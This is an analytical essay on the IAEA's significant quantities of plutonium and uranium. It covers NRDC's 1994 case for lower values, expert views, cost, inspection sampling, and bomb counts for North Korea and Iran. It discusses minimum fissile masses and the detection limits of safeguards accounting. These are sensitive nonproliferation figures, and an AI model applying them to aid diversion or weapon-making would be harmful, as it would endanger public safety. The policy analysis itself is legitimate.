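Cochran and Paine proposed 1 kg for plutonium and uranium-233, and 3 kg for uranium-235. They rejected the IAEA's claim that only the "highly sophisticated techniques" of the nuclear-weapon states reduce the amount needed for a weapon. American designers knew those techniques by the early 1950s and tested devices with much less material in 1951. By the 1990s the essential information was in the open literature. Safeguards also apply to every state without nuclear weapons that has joined the NPT, including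 technically advanced ones such as Japan and Germany. The IAEA should therefore set the quantities for a builder with access to advanced technology.

The last step of the argument is the strongest and seems hard to answer. Inspectors use one figure for every country, so it has to work for the most capable country they inspect. If the IAEA replied that industrial states are the least likely to cheat, it would be making a political judgement about particular governments, which a uniform quantity is meant to avoid.

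The 1 kg figure itself has weaker support. Cochran told the *New York Times* that it came from personal calculations, a close reading of government documents and conversations with weapon experts who would not be named. Outsiders can't check those conversations. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, Cochran's estimates for plutonium ranged from 1 to 3 kg, and NRDC chose the lowest. NRDC's uranium estimates are rough too, since the report's text and table differ by 0.5 to 1 kg for the same cases.

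Cochran and Paine also did not follow one of their own principles. They wrote that a well-designed system would set the significant quantity "considerably less" than the minimum for a weapon, because a state can take material from more than one source. But the 1 kg they proposed for plutonium equals their lowest estimate of that minimum, and the 3 kg they proposed for uranium is slightly above their lowest estimate for uranium. Either the proposed figures were too high or the principle matters less than they implied.

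To show the effect of a smaller SQ, they described a hypothetical fuel plant that processes 700 kg of plutonium a year. About 15 kg stays behind in the equipment each year, and the operator's instruments can measure this residue to within 10 percent. The uncertainty is therefore 1.5 kg after one year and 7.5 kg after five. With an SQ of 8 kg, the IAEA would become seriously concerned only after about five years. With an SQ of 4 kg, it would demand a clean-out during the third year, and with an SQ of 1 kg, within the first.

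The example is realistic, since it closely resembles the plant at Tokai, where 69 kg of plutonium had built up by 1994. Earlier clean-outs would have settled that discrepancy sooner, however much plutonium a bomb needs, but they would not have made a loss of 1 kg detectable. At the 0.5% error that the IAEA expects of fuel plants, the smallest loss that accounting can reliably detect in a throughput of 700 kg is about 11.5 kg. Accounting at the hypothetical plant therefore could not reliably detect a loss of 8 kg, even before counting the other measurement errors that Cochran and Paine acknowledged but left out of their calculation.

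### What the weapon experts said in 1994

Reporters asked people who had worked on weapons about NRDC's numbers. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the American government on nuclear arms, told the *New York Times* that the plutonium quantity should fall "at least to four kilograms and perhaps somewhat less" if it was to represent the amount that is hazardous.

William Quirk, a weapon expert at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, did not much mind whether the right number was 4, 2 or 1 kg, but thought it probably made sense to lower the current number if that was economically feasible. Ted Taylor, a former bomb designer at Los Alamos, praised NRDC for a public service. The IAEA's own spokesman conceded that the estimates were too high.

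Carson Mark, who headed weapon design at Los Alamos from 1950 to 1970, disagreed. He accepted that sophisticated designers could make weapons with less material, but said it was not clear that terrorist groups could. He therefore called announcing a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake".

Mark and Garwin agreed more about the physics than the press coverage suggests, since both accepted that an expert needs less than 8 kg. They disagreed about which bomb-maker the significant quantity should be based on. Classification may also have limited what either could say. The *New York Times* noted that the minimum amounts had long been secret, and Garwin's 4 kg was the figure that the Department of Energy had recently approved for public use. An expert with a security clearance who believed 2 kg was enough could hardly have argued for it in a newspaper.

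Mark was answering a question about terrorists, which was natural in a month of smuggling scandals and after NRDC had cited the seizures in Germany. But the SQ exists to detect diversion by governments. *Fissile Materials Basics* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2009) explains that each state is responsible for protecting its own material from thieves, and that the IAEA has no legal authority over this protection. Mark's doubt about crude builders is a good reason not to tell the public that a terrorist can make a bomb from a kilogram of plutonium, but it doesn't justify assuming that a government with reactors, laboratories and years to prepare would build as crudely.

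The nuclear industry also objected. Marilyn Meigs, an official at the American subsidiary of British Nuclear Fuels, said that NRDC's hidden agenda was to shut down reprocessing. Cochran was fairly open about that goal, telling the same newspaper that the world would be better off without weapon-usable material in commerce. The motive does not affect how much plutonium a bomb takes, but it may help explain why NRDC chose the lowest figure it could defend.

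The *New York Times* also reported that some weapon experts suspected disinformation had inflated the old figures, to persuade aspiring nuclear states that bombs were difficult to build. The history of the 8 kg figure does little to support this suspicion, because it came from a cost estimate, where an overestimate could go uncorrected without anyone intending to mislead.

### The assumed builder and the smallest explosion that counts

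According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the amount of material a weapon needs depends on the material's enrichment, the sophistication of the design and the intended power of the explosion. Inspectors can measure enrichment, but the other two depend on the adversary, so whoever sets a significant quantity has to make assumptions about them.

The IAEA's definition covers a device of any explosive power, although the UN experts' 8 kg was for a warhead like those of 1945. Low estimates such as NRDC's count a device with a far weaker explosion as a bomb. Much of the gap between 8 kg and 1 kg therefore comes from disagreement about what counts as a bomb, which better physics would not resolve.

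The agency's definition depends on what inspectors can rule out, and they cannot rule out a weak first bomb. Defenders of the current figure can plausibly predict that a government would hardly risk sanctions or war for a feeble weapon, and that its first bomb would be powerful and dependable. But a government that wanted to frighten a neighbour or announce its new status might be content with a weak bomb, and even an explosion smaller than Nagasaki's would alarm the neighbour.

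The IAEA's plutonium figure is too high by the agency's own definition. The evidence that 4 kg is enough for a weapon is good, and a builder who lost a quarter of the material along the way would need to start with only a little over 5 kg. The case for 1 kg assumes a highly skilled builder, a weak explosion and no losses, and it relies on unnamed experts. The same reasoning suggests that 25 kg of uranium is too high for a capable state, but how much too high is less certain.

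### The lower American figures

The United States uses several quantities of its own, and most of them are smaller. Its Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies its strictest security and accounting rules to companies that hold a "formula quantity" of 5,000 grams or more, calculated as

$$F = U_{235} + 2.5\,(U_{233} + Pu)$$

where each term is a mass in grams and the uranium-235 counts only if the enrichment is 20 percent or more. Plutonium alone reaches the limit at 2 kg and uranium-235 alone at 5 kg. Mixtures count as well, so a company with 1 kg of plutonium and 2.5 kg of uranium-235 would also be over it.

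The Department of Energy, which owns the weapon laboratories, sorts material by how attractive it would be to a bomb-maker. In 1995 its strictest category began at 2 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of uranium-235 for metal and other pure products, and at 6 kg or 20 kg for solutions, oxides and other high-grade compounds. Its planning figure for plutonium, which Moore calls the "DOE SQ", is 4 kg.

| Figure | Plutonium | Uranium-235 in HEU |
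|---|---|---|
| IAEA significant quantity | 8 kg | 25 kg |
| US strictest protection, high-grade compounds (Department of Energy) | 6 kg | 20 kg |
| Garwin, 1994 | 4 kg or somewhat less | none given |
| US strictest protection, metal (Department of Energy) | 2 kg | 5 kg |
| Cochran and Paine's proposal | 1 kg | 3 kg |

The 2 kg and 5 kg figures are thresholds for guarding material, so they don't necessarily reflect what the US government thinks a bomb requires. A guard force has good reason to act well below one bomb's worth, because a thief may come back for more or have an accomplice at another site. Guards can also protect 2 kg about as easily as 8 kg, whereas inspectors measuring a year's production would find a 2 kg loss much harder to detect than an 8 kg loss.

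The figures are still hard to reconcile with Mark's objection. The United States applies its strictest rules from 2 kg of plutonium to prevent theft, although thieves would find it harder than governments to make a bomb from so little. The IAEA uses 8 kg for governments. Different purposes explain part of this gap, but on technical grounds the smaller figure would suit governments better.

The American and IAEA figures are closer for the material inspectors usually find in civil plants. Most of that is oxide powder, solution or finished fuel, for which the nearest American figures are 6 and 20 kg, a quarter and a fifth below the IAEA's 8 and 25 kg. The fourfold gap is for metal, to which the IAEA assigns a shorter conversion time but not a smaller significant quantity.

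### Material from several sites

Cochran and Paine argued for setting the significant quantity below the minimum for a weapon because a government could take the material for one bomb from several places. How serious this problem is depends on what kinds of plants the country has.

For countable items, the agency's sampling method already deals with much of the problem of material being taken in small amounts from several places. Suppose a country has four stores, and inspectors at each one check enough cans to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg from that store. If 2 kg disappears from each store, the inspectors at any one store have about a 47 percent chance of missing it. The chance that all four teams miss it is $0.47^4$, or about 5 percent, the same as if the whole 8 kg had come from one store. This property lets inspectors treat each group of items in a fuel plant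 separately.

The result holds only if inspectors apply the same standard everywhere, and they may not do so for small stocks. Heinonen's figures on timeliness counted only the intervals in which a plant held at least one SQ. A laboratory with 5 kg of separated plutonium has less than one SQ today but would have more than one if the SQ were 4 kg. The change would be larger for research reactors. If a fuel assembly holds 400 grams of uranium at 90 percent enrichment, a site needs 70 assemblies to reach 25 kg of uranium-235, but only nine to reach 3 kg.

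The claim that a smaller SQ means more frequent inspections is sounder when limited to sites that now hold less than one SQ. Those sites would move to the monthly schedule that sites with several SQs already follow and would stay on. Cochran and Paine made this narrower claim, writing that inspectors would have to visit small stocks more often in case a state combined them.

Plants that process powder or liquid are harder to safeguard, because a small loss at each can fall well within normal measurement error, whatever the significant quantity is. A limit for the whole country, like the one the State Department proposed in 1977, would address the problem more directly. The IAEA's newer state-level plans move in this direction, but they cannot cover two governments that pool their material, or one that adds smuggled plutonium to its own.

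### Too loose for some materials, too tight for others

The SQs may also be poorly matched to one another, which lowering them all by the same factor would not fix. Moore sees an arguable "hole" in the system if a state can divert enough for a weapon without detection, and cites a 2016 article by Goddard, Solodov and Fedchenko in *The Nonproliferation Review*. Using only open sources, they compared the SQs of different materials with the categories that national regulators use. They concluded that the current values may under-regulate some materials while imposing disproportionately tight accounting on others. Better-matched values could make safeguards more effective and cheaper, though they acknowledged drawbacks.

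The IAEA's broad categories make such mismatches likely. Nearly all plutonium counts the same, but a regulator could reasonably set a smaller quantity for weapon-grade metal, or a larger one for plutonium from long-burned reactor fuel. The Union of Concerned Scientists would oppose any loosening. It argues that states with advanced weapon skills could use reactor-grade plutonium too, and that plutonium of every composition needs rigorous safeguards. This is a reason not to raise the figure for reactor-grade material, but it doesn't weaken the case for lowering the weapon-grade figure.

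Uranium enriched to just below 20 percent is the clearest candidate for under-regulation, because its SQ is three times as large as that of uranium just above 20 percent. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that independent analysis strongly suggests this material could be used directly in a weapon, although a weapon would need more of it than of weapon-grade uranium. Several new reactor designs would run on such fuel, including TerraPower's Natrium, which the company plans to build in Wyoming and eventually export. Lyman's November 2025 article, whose description of the SQ Moore disputed, was about this fuel. If Lyman is right, the change in the SQ at 20 percent deserves at least as much scrutiny as the 25 kg value above it.

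### The argument since 2021

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (NPEC), a research group in Washington, took up Cochran's case in a report on the Middle East. NPEC (2021) concluded that inspections tied to the SQ need to be substantially more frequent. Al Jazeera's *Iran nuclear deal*, a news article on the report, quotes its statement that the values "are not just old, they are dangerously obsolete". The group's director, Henry Sokolski, wanted the IAEA to cut them by more than half, to below 4 kg for plutonium and 12.5 kg for uranium-235. Cochran, by then retired, still stood by the lower figures of 1995. NPEC (2025) still called the quantities "overly generous" in course slides updated that October.

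Sokolski's cut is easier to defend than NRDC's because its plutonium figure relies only on what the American government has acknowledged, though it still needs independent estimates for uranium. Moore, writing in December 2025, wanted the IAEA to keep evaluating the gap and to adjust the quantities if the risk of leaving them alone became too great, but did not propose a number.

IAEA spokesman Fredrik Dahl told Al Jazeera that the agency's measures enable it to detect the diversion of less than one SQ in good time. This is right for countable items, though the chance of detection falls as the loss gets smaller. For a large reprocessing plant, his claim has to depend on seals, cameras and inspectors.

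## Why the values have not been revised

In 1994 Cochran and Paine urged the IAEA to adopt smaller quantities. They later reprinted the agency's answer and press reports of the dispute at the back of their report.

### The exchange of 1994

Cochran and Paine wrote to Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, on 18 August, four days before NRDC released its findings. They formally asked him to cut the quantities for direct-use material eightfold and offered to go through the analysis with the agency's staff. They also wrote to Hazel O'Leary, the American energy secretary. In the letter to Blix, they described the quantities as a test of whether safeguards protect against "diversion or theft", although protection against theft is the job of each country's own guards. The agency could have dismissed part of the request for that reason, but it did not raise the point in its reply.

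An IAEA spokesman, David Kyd, responded first, telling the *Wall Street Journal* of 23 August that the agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high. "We are in the hands of our member states," he said. "They set the benchmarks." According to Kyd, the 121 member states preferred the higher figures partly because lower ones would make inspections substantially more expensive. The agency had 200 inspectors and was spending $68 million a year to inspect about 1,000 facilities in 60 countries. Kyd thought the cost could easily double if the agency had to account for cumulative losses at lower levels.

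SAGSI recommended the benchmarks, the agency's staff adopted them as provisional guidelines, and the Board heard about them afterwards. Blix might therefore have been able to change them without a vote. But member states control the budget, so if he had lowered the figures alone, he would have set a goal he could not fund.

The nuclear industry worried about its own costs. Meigs, of British Nuclear Fuels, told the *New York Times* that companies would have to install new instruments in factories, trucks, planes and trains, and that nobody would do it because of the expense. His concern about transport seems out of place, since the significant quantity guides what inspectors look for and does not prescribe equipment for vehicles. His concern about factories seems better founded, since the clean-out at Tokai that began that year cost the operator about $100 million, more than the IAEA then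 spent on inspections worldwide.

Meigs also said that no diversion had ever taken place from a safeguarded site. This was too strong, because Iraq had reprocessed a small amount of plutonium in violation of its safeguards agreement, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress. Meigs had a stronger case in arguing that governments should concentrate on getting renegade nations to accept the existing safeguards, because Iraq's main effort was at sites that inspectors did not know about.

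Bruno Pellaud, the Deputy Director General in charge of safeguards, gave the formal reply on 13 September. He agreed that the values came from analyses more than 25 years old. He wrote that the agency had reviewed the values repeatedly since then, each time weighing mass, isotopic composition, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of safeguards, and had found "not sufficient justification to change SQ values".

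Under the agency's definition of the SQ, cost does not belong in that list, because it is the only one of the four factors with no bearing on whether someone could make a bomb from a given amount of plutonium. Pellaud's letter is therefore good evidence that the agency kept 8 kg partly because it could afford to inspect for that amount, which is also the explanation Kyd had given.

The letter does not say when the reviews took place, who carried them out or what masses they considered. If SAGSI carried them out, its reports are confidential. Outsiders cannot tell whether any reviewer concluded that a bomb needed less than 8 kg and then set the finding aside because of the expense.

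Pellaud added that detection is a continuum, so inspectors have some chance of noticing a diversion of any size. The sampling of plutonium cans shows that he is right, and this is a reason to worry less about the exact figure, but the same argument would justify a figure of 12 kg equally well.

### A question the weapon states did not answer

The IAEA has no weapon designers of its own and depends on the nuclear-weapon states for advice about how much material a bomb needs. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that Blix asked those states in 1990 whether the agency should revise its definitions, and that he received no response. Cochran and Paine later raised the same question.

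The congressional study traces the existing values to information that the weapon states supplied in the mid-1960s. That is doubtful, because the United Nations annex credits a Swedish study instead. But the congressional study is probably right that the agency lacked an authoritative basis for new values. The weapon states may have kept quiet because any figure would have revealed something about their designs, and a low one would also have raised their contributions as members.

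By the time of NRDC's letter, the United States had in effect given part of an answer. Its official statement about 4 kg, in a Department of Energy classification bulletin of February 1994, covered plutonium and uranium-233 but gave no figure for uranium-235. According to the congressional study, the statement might make it easier for Washington to discuss a lower SQ with the agency, but the government was reluctant, largely because a lower quantity would require more money. O'Leary had told the *Wall Street Journal* that she had asked her experts to review the question and wanted to open a dialogue quickly, but the IAEA did not change its figures.

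### What the reforms of the 1990s changed instead

Pellaud's letter had said that the agency was studying its parameters, including the SQs, as part of a larger reform. The reform was Programme 93+2, which the agency launched in July 1993 in response to Iraq and meant to complete in about two years. Pellaud and Hooper explain that the agency timed its proposal to reach the Board in March 1995, before that year's NPT conference. The IAEA's 1994 outline of the programme lists a cost analysis of existing safeguards as the first of six tasks, so the staff were at least gathering the figures needed to estimate the cost of a smaller SQ.

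Programme 93+2 examined the SQ question "to some extent", according to the congressional study, but this was not its main purpose. The agency's abstract for IAEA's *Programme 93+2* emphasises assurance that states have no undeclared activities, with material accountancy remaining the cornerstone of safeguards under a much wider inspection regime.

According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, the Board divided the proposals in March 1995 into those that existing agreements allowed and those that needed new legal authority. It approved the first group in June. That September the General Conference asked the Director General for clear proposals on the second group (IAEA 1995). These became the Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997. Both groups of measures concerned information and access, and the reform did not change the significant quantities.

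Cost also shaped these reforms. In 1998 the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that member states expected the stronger system to be cost-neutral, with cuts in some routine inspections paying for the new measures. A smaller SQ would have added work at the declared plants where governments hoped to save money. *Efficiency of IAEA Safeguards Implementation and Innovation* (Cooley, Khlebnikov et al., 2022) reports later savings, with integrated safeguards eliminating several hundred days of inspection at ordinary power reactors alone.

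In 1993 the agency tightened its safeguards without changing the SQ. It stated a goal of detecting the diversion of one SQ from all of a state's facilities taken together, much as the State Department had proposed for plutonium in 1977. It also raised inspections from one to four a year at sites that held less than one SQ of direct-use material, if the state's total at such sites exceeded half an SQ (4 kg of plutonium or 12.5 kg of uranium-235). The agency was already basing extra inspections on the amounts that Sokolski later proposed as ceilings for the SQ itself.

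In 2009 Larrimore proposed changes to SAGSI's parameters for states under integrated safeguards, including new definitions of the plutonium and natural uranium categories, and a different detection time for low-enriched uranium elsewhere. Larrimore's summary of these ideas includes no reduction of the 8 or 25 kg values. In it, Larrimore describes the ideas as suggestions that "could still be taken up".

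### Half the quantity, twice the inspections

The cost of a smaller SQ depends on how inspections would have to change. Moore's estimate, the simplest, is that cutting the plutonium figure from 8 to 4 kg would require inspections about twice as often. Moore thinks the effect on funding would be huge and that this makes the SQ a politically charged issue for an underfunded agency.

The monthly visits are meant to catch an abrupt diversion, and their timing does not depend on the SQ. Moore reasons that inspectors must come often enough that nobody can divert one SQ between visits. This would make sense if material could only leave a plant at a steady rate, since half the amount would then take half the time. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that a different SQ would generally change only how intensively inspectors work on each visit. Halving the detection time, by contrast, would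 double the number of visits.

Like Cochran and Paine, the study noted an exception for stocks now below one SQ. A laboratory with 6 kg of plutonium would get four visits a year under the 1993 rule. With an SQ of 4 kg, it would need monthly visits, three times as many.

At sites that already receive monthly visits, the extra work is in the sampling. In the sampling formula, halving the goal quantity halves $D$, the number of items that make it up, while $\beta$, the accepted chance of a miss, stays the same. The ratio of the new sample to the old is

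$$\frac{n_{\text{new}}}{n_{\text{old}}} = \frac{1-\beta^{2/D}}{1-\beta^{1/D}} = 1+\beta^{1/D}$$

Halving the goal quantity would always require less than twice the sample, because $\beta^{1/D}$ is always less than 1. With a 95 percent chance of detection, the sample grows by 22 percent if it takes two items to hold 8 kg, and by about 87 percent if it takes 21. If a single item already holds the whole goal quantity, the sample does not change. The whole visit would grow proportionally less than the sample, because inspectors also travel, audit the books and service cameras and seals, and a smaller SQ would not lengthen those tasks.

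Halving the significant quantity for plutonium to 4 kg would double the measurement accuracy needed. In a plant that handles powder or liquid with a measurement error of half a percent, accounting can reveal a loss of 8 kg if the plant processes less than about 486 kg of plutonium between complete inventories. For a loss of 4 kg, the limit is 243 kg. A plant running near the 486 kg limit would have to halve its measurement error or take complete inventories twice as often. More frequent inventories would help only if the loss occurred between two successive inventories. The operator would bear most of the cost, because the plant must shut down for each inventory.

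| Task | SQ of 8 kg | SQ of 4 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Visits a year to a store holding 200 kg of separated plutonium | 12 | 12 |
| Visits a year to a laboratory holding 6 kg (1993 rule) | 4 | 12 |
| Cans to test, out of 100 holding 2 kg each | 53 | 78 |
| Containers to test, out of 360 holding 0.375 kg each | 48 | 89 |
| Most plutonium a plant can process between inventories, at 0.5 percent error | 486 kg | 243 kg |

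Moore is right that a smaller SQ would cost more, but "twice as often" applies to only a minority of cases. Kyd's estimate was more modest. Responding to a proposal to cut the quantities eightfold, he thought spending could double, whereas an increase in proportion to the cut would have taken it from $68 million to $544 million. The formula gives results closer to Kyd's estimate. An eightfold cut would raise the number of 2 kg cans to test from 53 to 95 and the number of small containers from 48 to 243, but it would not change the schedule at large stores. Neither Kyd nor Moore showed a calculation, and a proper estimate would need the agency's list of what each site holds.

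### The call of 2021

The campaign for lower figures resumed in May 2021 with an NPEC report. In *Grim Prospect*, Lisowski (2021) estimated the casualties from a small nuclear explosion in each of five Middle Eastern cities and concluded that it could do as much harm to people as the bombs of 1945. If so, a definition of a bomb that excludes small explosions is hard to defend.

Lisowski worked under a contract with the US State Department, which in a 1977 cable had proposed the quantities that the IAEA still uses. The report carries the usual notice that its views are not the department's.

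NPEC released the report during talks on reviving the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Sokolski told Al Jazeera that the IAEA should cut the quantities by more than half and inspect at least twice as often. Moore's estimate rests on the same assumption as that demand, but Moore counts the more frequent inspections as a cost, while Sokolski presented them as a benefit. They would give a diverter less time, but the agency could inspect more often by changing its detection times, without changing the 8 kg quantity for plutonium.

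Fredrik Dahl, answering for the IAEA, said that the agency can detect the diversion of less than one SQ in good time through the measures it applies under a comprehensive agreement and, "where applicable", an Additional Protocol. Sokolski replied that Iran had not acceded to a protocol. A protocol helps inspectors to find undeclared sites, including those where a state might process diverted material, but it would not make the measurements at a plant more accurate.

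Dahl's answer resembles the one Pellaud gave 27 years earlier, but Pellaud was more careful and claimed only "some probability" of detecting a small diversion. Neither claimed in their answer that a bomb needs 8 kg. The agency has publicly defended the figure by citing the quality of its inspections rather than the amount of plutonium in a weapon.

### Which explanations the documents support

Cost is the best-supported explanation. Kyd and Pellaud both gave it as the agency's reason, and the congressional study gave it as Washington's. The agency's budget has also had little room for new work. Figures from Cooley and colleagues show that regular spending on safeguards rose from €110.2 million in 2010 to €142.9 million in 2019, or about 2.9 percent a year, a rate they attribute to member states' zero-growth policy. At that rate the budget would take 24 years to double. The material under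 safeguards grew nearly as fast, from 172,200 to 216,400 SQs, so spending per SQ rose only from about €640 to €660 and probably fell after inflation.

But cost explains only why inspectors look for a loss of 8 kg, not why the agency defines 8 kg as the amount for which it cannot rule out a bomb. The IAEA could have lowered the SQ to 4 kg and set an inspection goal of two SQs wherever it lacked the money or instruments to do better, as it once set goals of up to five SQs at some low-enriched uranium plants. This need not have changed the total inspection work. But governments would have seen a published gap between the amount that matters and the amount inspectors can reliably detect, which perhaps made the option unattractive.

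The states under inspection also had reasons to resist. Larrimore recalls that NPT members with large nuclear programmes felt over-inspected and pressed for more efficiency. Sokolski likewise expects resistance from states that "already chafe" at the present schedule. Their agreements would also restrict additional inspections, since the model agreement allows only one routine inspection a year at sites with up to five kilograms of plutonium. With an SQ of 4 kg, a laboratory holding 4.5 kg would have more than one SQ but would still be entitled to refuse a second routine visit. The four visits of the 1993 rule presumably depended on cooperation at the smallest sites.

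NRDC's figure of 1 kg would have caused a worse conflict. The model agreement lets a state have up to 1 kg of plutonium or HEU (counted by its uranium-235) exempted from safeguards on request, so a state could have legally removed a whole SQ of plutonium from inspection. To prevent this, the agency would have had to renegotiate its agreements one by one, which the congressional study considered much harder than applying new rules to future agreements. The agency could still change the number in its glossary despite both problems, but they would weaken the effect of the change.

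Cochran and Paine reported that one reason given for keeping the old values was that some plants could not meet even the existing standard. Pellaud's letter does not mention this, but the technical record makes it plausible. The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that conventional accounting could reliably detect a yearly loss of one SQ at reprocessing plants handling much more than 100 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Japan's Tokai plant, with a capacity of about 90 tonnes, was close to that limit. With an SQ of 4 kg, the limit would have fallen to around 50 tonnes, well below Tokai's capacity. The agency might then have had to declare more often that it could not rule out a diversion, even when nothing was missing. The change would have made little difference at Rokkasho, where accounting cannot detect even an 8 kg loss.

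The congressional study also doubted that a lower SQ would be the best use of new money, since the extra work would go mainly to declared sites in the countries with the largest nuclear programmes. Much of the agency's effort already went to Japan, Germany and Canada. Iraq had shown that secret plants were the larger danger, and the agency was not yet meeting its existing goals. In 1993 it fully met its timeliness goal at only 63 percent of the facilities with direct-use material, compared with 85 percent in 2000 by Heinonen's figures. It was therefore reasonable to spend any new money on finding hidden plants or making the scheduled visits. The study also cautioned that diversion from declared plants becomes more attractive if checks there become too weak, and this applies to the SQ as well.

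Officials could also have wanted to keep their records continuous, because the agency reports the material under its control in SQs every year. If it halved the plutonium figure, the reported total would jump even though the amount of material had not changed. This is a weak reason, since anyone with the underlying weights could recalculate the earlier years, and neither Kyd nor Pellaud offered it. A lower figure might raise a more awkward question about the agency's past findings that no state had diverted a significant quantity, but nothing in the 1994 exchange or the 2021 answer suggests that this influenced the decision.

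The agency's official values are still the 8 and 25 kg in its 2022 glossary, but its methods have changed. In 2023 the IAEA told its General Conference that it had introduced department-wide values for the performance targets in its state-level plans. The agency can now make its checks on a particular state stricter or looser by adjusting those targets, without changing the SQ. Governments and critics would find such a change much harder to notice than a new figure in the glossary, because the plans are internal.

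## What happens when significant quantities are used to count bombs

The 8 and 25 kg figures have stayed fixed for almost half a century. Governments, journalists and researchers now divide a country's stock of nuclear material by the significant quantity and present the result as the number of bombs the country could make. Cochran and Paine complained in 1995 that the public, the press and policymakers judged a country's bomb potential by the IAEA's values.

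A state whose bombs needed 12.5 kg of uranium-235 each would get twenty from a stock of 250 kg, and a state that could not build a working device would get none. The definition of the significant quantity makes this easy to miss, since a quick reader takes it to mean that one bomb needs 25 kg and concludes that 250 kg makes ten.

Cochran and Paine collected press clippings from the 1994 smuggling scare that show the significant quantity being used to count bombs. In July the *New York Times* cited experts' estimate that 264 pounds of plutonium could make 15 bombs, which is almost exactly 8 kg each. In August the paper described 0.028 ounces of highly enriched uranium as about a ten-thousandth of the amount needed for a bomb. That also implies about 8 kg per bomb, so the newspaper seems to have applied the plutonium figure to uranium.

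Observers tend to convert SQs into bombs only when they already doubt a government's intentions. The IAEA had 216,400 SQs under safeguards in 2019, and nobody reported that as 216,400 potential bombs. Most of the material belonged to countries that few people suspect, and much of it was plutonium still inside spent fuel.

### North Korea in 1994

In 1994 the CIA estimated that North Korea had separated 8 to 9 kg of plutonium, enough for one or two bombs. Cochran and Paine thought this count came from the old rule of thumb. But that rule gives only one bomb, since 8 to 9 kg is barely more than one SQ. Two bombs would mean 4 to 4.5 kg each, close to the 4 kg that the US government had just acknowledged could be enough. Whoever gave the upper estimate must have assumed less plutonium per bomb than the IAEA did.

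Cochran and Paine argued that with more sophisticated techniques North Korea could have as many as five bombs, or even more. Five bombs would work out to 1.6 to 1.8 kg of plutonium each, whereas the 1 kg that NRDC proposed as the new SQ would have given eight or nine bombs. So even NRDC did not treat its proposed SQ as a forecast of how much plutonium North Korea would put in a bomb. Its count of five is best read as an estimate of what a skilled builder might manage, and there was little public evidence that North Korea had such builders.

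A ninth kilogram of plutonium would raise the estimated number of bombs by only one-eighth, but the assumed mass per bomb changed it fivefold. That difference mattered because there was so little plutonium. A government with one bomb has none left after a test, a government with two can test one and keep the other, and a government with five has a small arsenal. Military planners would have prepared differently for each case.

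The choice of figure made less difference for diplomats trying to keep North Korea from having any bomb. Every estimate, including one based on the 6.1 kg in the Nagasaki bomb, put the plutonium at about one bomb's worth or more.

### The one-year breakout standard

In 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The negotiators judged the limits largely by "breakout time", which the Obama White House defined as the time Iran would need to acquire enough fissile material for one weapon if it broke its commitments. The White House said the deal would extend breakout time from two or three months to at least a year for the first decade.

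*Section 3*, the Arms Control Association's guide to the deal, puts the material for one weapon at roughly 25 kg of uranium enriched above 90 percent. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, had already used 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium in 2012, according to The Forward's *Study*. This is slightly less than one SQ, because an SQ counts only the uranium-235. The breakout standard is therefore closer to the United Nations cost estimate of 1967 than to the IAEA's table.

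Breakout time depends on how much enriched uranium a country has, how far it has enriched it, how fast its centrifuges work, and how much material one bomb needs. The deal restricted the first three. It allowed Iran to enrich uranium in 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type and to keep up to 300 kg of low-enriched uranium gas. The amount needed for one bomb was a convention, and the one-year estimate depended on it. With the same centrifuges, Iran would have needed at most about six months to produce half that amount, and at most about six weeks to produce 3 kg.

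The White House also said that the reduced stock would not be enough for even a single weapon. Uranium makes up about two-thirds of the gas by weight, so 300 kg of the gas contains about 7 kg of uranium-235. That is too little for a weapon at 25 kg or 12.5 kg each, but at NRDC's 3 kg it would be enough for one even if Iran recovered only half of the uranium-235.

Still, the deal made breakout much slower, whatever figure one uses. The measure also helped governments follow what happened next. In January 2019, American intelligence agencies put the breakout time at about one year, according to the Arms Control Association (2021). By December 2020, after the United States had left the deal and Iran had begun to exceed its limits, the breakout time had fallen to three or four months.

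The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* warns against reading too much into breakout calculations. They measure only the time a country needs to produce enough uranium gas for one bomb, and making a weapon from the gas would take several more months or longer. Iran was also very unlikely to leave the NPT for a single untested weapon, and producing material for several would take longer. Breakout time therefore understates how long Iran would need for a usable arsenal.

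But the association also reports that American intelligence thought Iran more likely to use secret plants, for which a calculation based on declared centrifuges gives no warning. The point about several weapons was also much weaker by 2025. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025) estimated that Iran might enrich enough uranium for five weapons in about a week, because it had already done most of the enrichment.

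### Iran's uranium at 60 percent

Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent in April 2021. A stock of $m$ kilograms at enrichment $e$ contains $m \times e$ kilograms of uranium-235, so the number of bombs in the usual count is

$$N = \frac{m \times e}{q}$$

where $q$ is the uranium-235 assumed for each bomb. With $q$ at 25 kg, one bomb's worth of 60 percent uranium is 25 divided by 0.6, or about 42 kg. A stock of 400 kg holds 240 kg of uranium-235, which is 9.6 SQs.

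Like many press reports, B1TV's *Raport secret*, a Romanian news report of November 2024, stated that by the IAEA's definition, about 42 kg of 60 percent uranium could theoretically make one weapon if Iran enriched it further to 90 percent. The IAEA's definition does not require further enrichment, since the agency classes 60 percent uranium as direct-use material.

The latest official figures for Iran's stock of uranium "enriched up to 60%" are for 13 June 2025, the day Israel began its attacks. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to its Board, gives the stock as 440.9 kg, which is 10.6 SQs. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg, and the agency estimated the rest from Iran's declarations and the plants' operating records.

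The uranium is enriched "up to" 60 percent, so some of it is probably below that level. Lincy and Milhollin therefore assumed 54 percent in their calculations. At 54 percent, the stock would hold 9.5 SQs.

The public counts vary more than this. CBS News' *Trump envoy Steve Witkoff says Iran claimed it had enough enriched uranium* listed several in March 2026. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, had said around 10, and the *Wall Street Journal* around 12. The president of the Institute for Science and International Security had said 19, but that was a forecast of what Iran could produce within three months. Witkoff said Iran's negotiators had claimed 460 kg of 60 percent uranium, enough for 11 bombs. By the IAEA's figure, 460 kg is 11.04 SQs, so the Iranians were evidently using the same formula.

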